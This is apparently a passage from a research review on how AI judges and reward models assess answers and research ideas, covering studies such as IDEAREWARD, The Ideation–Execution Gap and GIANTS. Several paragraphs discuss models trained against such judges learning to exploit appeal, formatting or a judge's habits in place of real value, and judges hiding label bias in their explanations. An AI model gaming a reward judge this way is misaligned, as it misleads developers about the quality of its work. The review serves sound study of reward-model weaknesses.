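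AI judges also tend to overvalue visible structure and explicit reasoning. Invented references are the clearest example, since they add nothing to an answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges, and that AI judges favour long answers more than people do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges that could not look up the sources still preferred answers with more diverse citations, and did so more strongly than people.

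In *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI systems that analyse data, three AI judges agreed with users' votes about two thirds of the time. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while users cared more about visual clarity. The judges may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed with users, because a user may be too impressed by an attractive chart.

*Too Good to Be Real?* studied votes on Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, and asked language models to write answers at four levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, which real voters don't particularly reward. When four models tried to pick the most popular of four real answers, they were right only 8 to 16 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Votes measure engagement, so the models may have picked better answers than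 the voters did, but a developer can't assume that an AI judge can predict how readers will respond.

An AI judge can also have an overwhelming preference where readers have only a slight one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers and a panel of AI judges compared short stories by models that reason before they write with stories by models that don't. The reasoning models' stories got 55.2 per cent of the readers' votes, but the panel chose them in 59 of 60 pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the readers' votes correspond to a score gap of about 0.2 and the panel's choices to a gap of about 4.1. The panel judged finished stories, so it wasn't reacting to reasoning on the page. It tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and rating), so it may have been rewarding a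 style.

Reading the judge's explanations may not expose such habits. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labelled answers with who had written them or when. The judges preferred answers labelled "expert" to those labelled "human", and ranked both above answers credited to a language model. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to those dated 1950. They rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations.

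### What experts prefer

Experts can check an answer's content as well as its presentation. Much of the evidence on using their judgment to train models concerns research ideas, because some scientific conferences publish their peer reviews.

In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can predict which ideas reviewers prefer. They took papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model reduce each one to a proposal with a title, a research question, motivations, methods and an experiment plan. They then paired accepted papers with rejected ones from the same conference and research area, keeping only pairs whose average reviewer scores differed by at least half a point. For a second set, they paired similar papers from the same three-month window, one of which had collected citations at least twice as fast as the other.

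| Judge | Picked the idea reviewers preferred | Picked the idea with more citations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight general reward models | 48.4–51.9% | 43.7–50.8% |
| Five language models with instructions for reviewing | 49.3–62.8% | 50.3–58.8% |
| Xin and colleagues' reward model (Qwen version) | 67.8% | 72.4% |

The general reward models, which were trained on people's choices between ordinary chatbot answers, did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas. They did even worse when one idea came from a person and the other from a language model. In these pairs they agreed with two human experts only 8 to 41 per cent of the time, apparently because they rewarded the language models' writing.

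Xin and colleagues trained their own reward model on 19,670 pairs. Some came from older reviews and citation records. Others were artificial, such as a sound idea paired with a version that a language model had made worse in one respect. The model is small, with about 8 billion parameters, but it outperformed GPT-5.5 on every measure. It also agreed with the experts on 98 per cent of the pairs that compared a person's idea with a language model's. That figure may overstate how well it judges ideas, because its training data included pairs of this kind and it could have learned to recognise AI writing.

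The researchers also tried using the model to filter ideas. Language models proposed seven ideas on each of 60 topics, and several judges, including the new model, each picked the best idea on each topic. Two experts then compared the picks without being told to expect a winner in every case. Excluding ties, they preferred the new model's pick to a general reward model's 81.6 per cent of the time. They preferred it to GPT-5.5's 63.3 per cent of the time, a lead that could have been due to chance.

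Specialised training therefore recovers some of what experts see, but at 68 per cent accuracy, about one verdict in three is still wrong. Existing AI judges are particularly weak at assessing novelty. Xin and colleagues gave four of them 50 ideas from papers that were already public, and the judges rated between 42 and 100 per cent of the ideas as novel. One judge found the original paper for 80 per cent of the ideas but still gave every idea a high novelty score.

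### Ideas that look better than they turn out

Experts can also misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers on the results. 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Different reviewers had scored the same ideas as proposals before the work began.

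| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored clearly higher than the human ideas, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four measures. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis that used one average score per idea. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so it is weak evidence about the ideas that current models produce.

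The study is better evidence about the reviewers. Their scores for the proposals were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores for the finished papers, and the AI ideas that most excited reviewers as proposals tended to excite them less as papers. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the experiments had shown improvements, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak measures and high computing costs that the proposal reviewers had overlooked.

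Some AI proposals also included plans that were impractical to carry out. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had described as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Researchers made this kind of substitution for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

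A language model trained with a reward model that predicts reviewers' opinions of proposals would learn to write proposals like these. The remedy, as with hindsight ratings by users, is to judge after the outcome is known, but here that took 103 hours of skilled work per idea.

### Learning from citations

Fields produce a slower verdict without anyone paying for it, because researchers cite the work they build on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used this record to train two models. They define a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future,

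I(p) = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …,

where c₁ is the number of new citations in its first year, c₂ the number in its second year, and so on. Nobody can observe this sum, so they used the citations that papers had collected so far. Their method has four steps:

1. They matched papers from the same field and a similar date, because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, this gave 720,341 pairs.
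2. They labelled the paper with significantly more citations as the better one.
3. They trained a judge model to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and choose. It earned 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.
4. They trained a second model to read a paper and propose follow-up ideas, and the judge compared the ideas with one another. Each idea's reward was the share of its rivals that it beat, so an idea that won three of four comparisons earned 0.75.

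To be scored correct, the judge had to pick the right paper in both orders, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time. Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it reached 83.1 per cent. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics, so the judge had learned something that applies across subjects.

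The evidence for the idea model is weaker. Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred its ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. But the figure was 73.0 per cent when the untrained judge supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't require citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Given Si and colleagues' results, a proposal's high score is a poor reason to expect good research from it, and these scores came from AI judges.

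### Anticipating a later insight

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, use later papers differently, rewarding a model for arriving at an insight that researchers reached. A language model reads a published paper, identifies two earlier papers whose ideas the published paper combined, and writes down that paper's central insight. The model in training sees only summaries of the two earlier papers and has to propose what follows from them. An AI judge scores its proposal from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and this score is the reward.

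For example, one earlier paper might show that deep neural networks can predict promising actions, and another that a program can improve by playing against itself. The insight to anticipate is that combining the two can produce a program that plays Go better than any human, as AlphaGo did.

He-Yueya and colleagues trained a small model on 10,335 such cases from research on language, all published before July 2023, and tested it on later papers from eight fields. Its average similarity score was 34 per cent higher than that of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. The researchers used one AI judge for training and another for the test, to make it harder for the model to score well by exploiting one judge's habits. The test judge's scores on 60 proposals correlated well with those of two doctoral students (0.76).

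A well-written proposal with the wrong content scores low under this reward because it doesn't resemble the published insight. However, a proposal with a better idea than the published one also scores low. The task is also easier than research, since someone who knows the answer has already chosen the two papers to combine. And because the reward depends on resemblance, a proposal can score well by matching a published insight that was wrong.

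### One researcher's taste

Citations add up the opinions of a whole field, but researchers disagree about what is worth doing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the preferences of individual researchers, mainly in quantum computing. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It then predicts a choice between two proposals from

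U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments,

where each x is the difference between the proposals on one criterion and each w is how much the researcher cares about it. The adjustments are rules for particular circumstances. Suppose one proposal leads by 2 points on novelty and trails by 1 on generality. A researcher who weights the two criteria equally prefers it (2 − 1 = 1), while one who cares three times as much about generality prefers the other (2 − 3 = −1). Both can agree on every score.

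Hindsight is used only during training. A "teacher" model is given information about what happened after each proposal, such as later results and citations, and uses it to work out why a "student" model misjudged the proposal. The teacher then rewrites the student's scoring guide and rules, and a check removes anything that reveals the outcome. With one of the models tested, the student agreed with the reference choices on 66.7 per cent of pairs when the teacher had hindsight and 53.3 per cent when it didn't. A panel of AI judges that also had the later evidence made the reference choices, so these figures measure agreement with informed AI opinion, not with the judgment of a field.

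Seven researchers then each made 15 choices to adapt the system to them and 10 more to test it. On a score that gives more weight to confident choices, the adapted system reached 0.693, while the shared version, which had no data about the individual, reached 0.680. With only 70 test choices, that difference is too small to show that the system had learned anyone's personal taste. Fan and colleagues also tried the system with 20 researchers. They measured success by whether the researchers opened, refined or adopted the proposals it ranked highly, which are all forms of engagement, even though adopting a proposal is a serious commitment.

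### Do citations and reviews also reward fashion?

A common objection to these methods is that scientists, like other readers, can favor work for reasons other than its value. They cite papers on fashionable topics and by famous colleagues, and reviewers may be swayed by good presentation. A model trained on their judgments would then learn what appeals to scientists rather than what is intellectually valuable.

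Tong and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Their citation-trained judge also predicted which of two papers had received more attention online, with 86.3 per cent accuracy. It could hardly have done so well if citations and online attention were unrelated, but good papers may attract both, so the result doesn't show that the judge had learned to favour fashionable papers. One example of the judge's reasoning included "citation momentum" alongside the paper's practical relevance. The improvement from training was still 8 to 12 percentage points when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic or on very similar topics, so fame and hot topics can't explain all of it. Packaging could still explain it, because the judge saw only titles and abstracts.

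Two tests of the judge against peer reviews gave very different results. Tong and colleagues found that it picked the paper with the better reviews 88.5 per cent of the time. When Xin and colleagues tested a version of it on their own pairs, it picked the reviewers' choice only 51.6 per cent of the time. Besides using different pairs, the tests used different kinds of text. Tong and colleagues used the original abstracts, which usually report results, while Xin and colleagues used proposals that a language model had rewritten in a standard form without results. The judge may have been relying on the results or the original presentation, which the rewritten proposals lacked.

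Defenders of these methods can reply that people who judge slowly and with good information are less swayed by appeal. A researcher who builds on a method finds out whether it works, and fashions have time to pass. Si and colleagues' experiment supports this, since reviewers stopped favouring the more exciting proposals once they had seen results.

The reply still works if experts are somewhat swayed by appeal. In the earlier example, answer A has a value of 2 and no appeal, while B has a value of 0.5 and an appeal of 2.5. If an expert counts appeal at a fraction λ of its full weight, B scores 0.5 + 2.5λ against A's 2, so A, the more valuable answer, wins most comparisons whenever λ is below 0.6. At λ = 0.25, A wins 71 per cent of the time.

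But training can undo this advantage. At λ = 0.25, a model gains more from adding over 4 points of appeal than from adding one point of value, and appeal may be much easier to produce. The field's own verdict is slow and informed, but Tong and colleagues' judge predicts it in seconds from an abstract, so a proposal only has to persuade the judge, and nobody tests whether it works. The labels may also reflect passing fashions, since Xin and colleagues' benchmark used citations to papers that were at most about 18 months old. Using older papers and occasional real experiments would make the reply stronger.

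### From research ideas to explanations

None of these studies tested explanations for ordinary readers, and their reward models may not work well on them. A research idea has to be new to the field, while an explanation only has to be new to its reader, so a judge of research ideas could mark down the plain reef answer because biologists already know everything in it. Xin and colleagues also found that judges trained on one kind of verdict did poorly on others even within machine-learning research, and going from research proposals to explanations of coral reefs seems a much larger change.

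Experts can judge some parts of intellectual value better than others. They can check whether an explanation is true and covers what matters most. They can also catch omissions, which readers miss when they rate an explanation in hindsight. But experts may be poor judges of whether a beginner will follow the explanation, because they can fill in missing steps without noticing. Measuring retention and transfer still requires testing the reader.

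A developer could divide the judging between experts and beginners. Experts would compare two explanations of the same topic, marking errors and missing steps, and the developer would discard any explanation that failed this check. Beginners would then read the rest and try to solve new problems. Matching the explanations by topic and length, as Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and date, would keep the developer from mistaking an interesting subject for a good explanation.

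Explanations have no equivalent of citations, since readers don't leave a public record of what helped them understand. The nearest thing may be a teacher's decision to reuse an explanation after marking the students' work. This signal is slow, but it comes from someone who knows the subject and has seen where beginners go wrong. A developer would have to ask teachers for it and check that they kept the explanation because students learned from it, not because the class enjoyed it.
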